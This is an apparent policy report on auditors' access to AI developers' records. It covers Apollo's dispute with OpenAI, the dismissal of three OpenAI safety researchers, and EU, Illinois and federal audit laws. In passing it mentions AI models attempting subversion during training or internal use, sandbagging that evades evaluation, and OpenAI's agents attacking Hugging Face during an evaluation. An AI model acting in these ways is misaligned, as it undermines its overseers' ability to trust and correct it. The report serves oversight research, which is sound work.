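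OpenAI, Goodfire's host, considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information, as cited by thezvi, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that may one day receive another offer has some reason to stay on good terms with the bidder.

In September, evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Publication rights alone wouldn't prevent retaliation, because a developer could let an auditor publish a critical report in full and then refuse to renew the agreement.

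### The dismissal of three researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with that person. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

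OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak says the company told him he had breached trust by communicating with a third party through unsanctioned channels.

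The three had also been warning colleagues about possible new model architectures that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. They fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to close a channel for outside oversight. OpenAI's research leaders have said they agree with the three that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

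The public evidence doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified. Disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality rules, even against employees with good motives. Either way, the dismissals may make OpenAI employees hesitate to tell an auditor something troubling about a model's architecture, especially if they aren't on the approved list. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing which subjects they can raise with auditors directly, and promising not to punish anyone who does so in good faith.

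### Apollo's complaint about its access

In early December, according to EconoTimes, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, though it also called the pilot an ambitious first step. Meinke's new complaint was that OpenAI wasn't providing even the access it had promised.

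Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that someone would try to influence the decisions publicly while talks were continuing. Infobae, citing a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

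The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run is one part of one model's training but could still be a huge amount of material. The disagreement seems to be about whether reviewing that run is the first step or the whole assignment. The November announcement offered Apollo selected models, checkpoints and relevant data for a first stage, and the passages thezvi quotes don't limit Apollo to a single run. Those passages do limit METR's first assessment to the largest reinforcement-learning run, which is close to what Chen described.

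One training run would be more useful for checking some of Apollo's four claims than others. Its transcripts and scores could show whether that run rewarded subversion, but not whether the model had picked up the tendency earlier, for instance from supervised fine-tuning on examples written by an older model. To check another claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need records of what the models did while working for OpenAI's staff, which a training run doesn't contain.

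Experts consulted by TechCrunch thought such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models follow their developers' aims. Nightingale's researchers similarly predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. They were judging the terms from outside, and OpenAI could still widen access before the four months are over. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. Neither has a publication date.

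## Who can require an AI company to give access?

METR and Apollo Research see internal records because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to share them. A court can order a company to produce records, but only for a lawsuit. Some newer laws and bills would give a regulator or an auditor access without the company's consent. The European Union's powers over general-purpose models are already in force, while the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers doesn't apply until 2028.

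| Law or bill | Who gets access | What they may see | From when | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documentation, other necessary information, the model and its source code | August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, some high-risk systems | Approved assessors | Training and test data; the model itself as a last resort | December 2027 or August 2028 | No certificate, so no sale |
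| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires each year | "All materials reasonably necessary" | January 2028 | No separate fine for withholding material |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No auditor | Not applicable | January 2026 and January 2027 | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | An annual auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | Necessary records, staff and systems | About a year after enactment or the first licence | Up to $1 million a day |

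### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe where the training data came from, how the developer filtered it, how much computing power training took, and why the developer made key design choices. But the developer writes it for a regulator, so it may omit doubts that staff expressed in emails.

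Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, also lets the Commission request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer faces a fine if it doesn't respond or if it supplies incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. METR, which relied on OpenAI's answers to its checklist, had no power to fine OpenAI.

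This power probably covers a sample of training data or a log of grader inputs, but the Commission has to connect each request to a duty in the Act. For example, no article forbids a developer from letting graders see the chain of thought, so the Commission would have to argue that it needed the log to judge whether the developer had properly assessed the model's risks.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92* to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission doesn't have to request documents before investigating these risks.

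The European Commission set out the details of these evaluations in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August. A decision requesting access can cover the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees". METR negotiated roughly the same access with Anthropic, but the Commission can demand it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were testing, and set a minimum speed and volume for queries.

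The list of what the Commission can request does not explicitly include training data. A lawyer could dispute whether training data is an "element" of a model, the regulation's general term for what developers must give access to. A request for the data as additional information would be harder to dispute.

The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared staff or resources. METR and Apollo have recent agreements with the companies whose models the Commission is most likely to examine, and METR accepts free use of their models. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between experienced evaluators and ones with no ties to the industry.

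A company under formal investigation also has less control over what counts as secret. The Commission can require it to justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe what it has blacked out. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The public still has no right to read the evaluation, so people may learn less from a compulsory inspection than from one of METR's redacted reports. But the Commission, like a bank supervisor, can act on what it finds. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

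A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, goes further than the Act on private evaluators. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. A developer can decline to sign and show compliance another way, and the code doesn't entitle any particular evaluator to access.

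### Data first, model last

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Some of these systems need a certificate from a "notified body", an assessor that a national authority has approved. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, as it stood in April 2026, sets out what the assessor may see at each stage.

1. The assessor examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, limited to what it needs for the task.
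2. It can ask the developer for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own.
3. It can ask for the model, including its parameters (weights), once it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It has to give reasons, and trade-secret law still applies.

Voluntary audits usually go in the reverse order, with the auditor querying the model first and perhaps never seeing the training data. The European sequence suits an assessor checking whether a hiring tool learned from biased records, because the evidence is in the data. It suits an assessor who suspects sandbagging less well, since well-chosen data and good test results wouldn't rule that out.

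The condition for the last stage is fairly sensible, though, because the assessor only has to show that the other methods couldn't answer the question and doesn't need to find signs of wrongdoing first. The penalty is also effective, because a developer who won't cooperate doesn't get a certificate. If the assessor finds that the training data breaks the rules, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again.

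*Article 74* gives similar rights to national market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. They have full access to the documentation and datasets of high-risk systems, but can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other checks inadequate.

Relatively few developers will deal with a notified body, however, because the requirement mainly concerns some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Developers of hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own software. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

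### What an Illinois auditor could ask for

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first American law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. It applies to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets these criteria, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

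The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework that covers the required subjects and whether it follows that framework. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for these checks, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Act keeps this right. The company may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

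The Act addresses access, but it doesn't list training data, grader code or staff messages, or set a procedure for deciding what is "reasonably necessary". That depends largely on the framework, which the company writes. For example, an auditor has a strong case for searching the training data if the company has promised in its framework to keep safety tests out of that data, but if the framework doesn't mention this, the company can argue that the auditor doesn't need to look.

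A compulsory audit could therefore still rest on documents the company selects. Suppose a company promises in its framework that senior staff will review cyberattack tests before each release. The auditor asks for evidence and receives twelve test reports and the minutes of twelve meetings, all genuine and correctly dated. If employees had run the tests 30 times and shown senior staff only the best results, the auditor could not tell from these documents. The auditor would need the full test log, but the company could object that it had promised a review of its tests, not of every run.

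The Act calls for generally accepted auditing standards, so an auditor who lacks evidence could qualify the opinion, as an accountant would. But no accepted standards yet specify how much evidence an audit of a frontier developer needs. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars payment that depends on the result, and bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company could still hire a less demanding auditor the following year.

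The penalties are another weakness. In the engrossed text, a company that fails to have an audit done faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The text sets no separate fine for withholding records from an auditor, although the state could argue that an audit without the necessary records doesn't count as one.

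State officials would struggle to detect the problem themselves. The company has to publish the auditor's report with redactions and explain them, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act protects safety staff who report violations to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor, so an employee who tells the auditor about a missing test log may have to rely on other laws for protection.

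### California and New York

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law firm Akerman says neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

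Incident reports are a poor substitute for access because the developer reports only what the law defines as an incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting. SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

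Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 concerned auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, which could help the public see who is qualified but wouldn't give auditors access to any company's records. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary under the bill as introduced, so a developer could have refused a certifier's requests and gone without a certificate.

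### The FRONTIER Act

A proposed federal law, H.R. 9925, would give auditors considerably more power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

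The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two levels of scrutiny. Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor could also question staff and examine systems. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough, as well as whether the company had kept its promises, and would report at least every six months.

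Several provisions would make it harder for a company to control the evidence.

- The verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report.
- It would send the report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before the government read it.
- Officials could read the unredacted report and the supporting records, and could challenge excessive redactions in the public version.
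- Refusing access would itself be an offence, with a fine of up to $1 million for each day it continued. Withholding a log for a month could cost $30 million.

These provisions wouldn't help the verifier find a record it had never heard of, but combined with the right to question staff, they would make it risky for a company to hand over only the documents that make it look good. The bill would also count any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt.

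By contrast, the White House Accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 creates no right of access. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so what the outside auditor sees will still depend on the company.

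### Arguments for and against a legal right

The best argument for a legal right of access is that voluntary access covers only companies that are willing to give it. A developer with something to hide can refuse, or can choose an agreeable auditor. Even a well-meaning developer has to consider that opening its records takes staff time and risks leaks, and that a rival can avoid both by staying closed. A law would impose the same work and risk on both companies. It could also make it harder for a company to punish a critical auditor by ending its access, provided that someone else chose the auditor. The Commission chooses its own experts, but in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act the company hires the auditor.

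The main objection is that a law could fix standards before anyone knows which ones work. If Congress required auditors to read every model's chain of thought, the rule would become much less useful once models did more of their reasoning without writing it down. Auditors might still keep doing the required check. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but warn that they could become "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry.

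Legislators can avoid this by writing general terms, but companies can then dispute what the terms cover, as they could in Illinois. In the EU's compromise, the Act grants a broad power, a regulation sets the procedure, and each decision specifies the exact materials. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government revoke a verifier's licence if technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. That would discourage verifiers from repeating old tests, but officials would need enough expertise to recognise an obsolete method.

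Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a non-profit that writes standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They expect it to adapt faster than a legislature. It could also help prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, especially if combined with the standard contract terms they also propose.

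There may also be too few auditors to do the work a law would require. METR's investigation of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. If a verifier had to answer eight questions of that size every six months, it would need eight or nine people working full time on a single developer. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by starting the duty only a year after the government licenses a verifier with room for a client. It would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Without that protection, there might be few organisations willing to accept the work, but it also gives verifiers less reason to be careful.

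The objection that audit methods are immature applies much more to judging a model's safety than to getting access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to measure either. But an auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to ask for a test log and compare it with the published results, or to report that the company refused to provide it. A legislature could reasonably require this kind of audit now and wait before asking auditors to certify that a model is safe.
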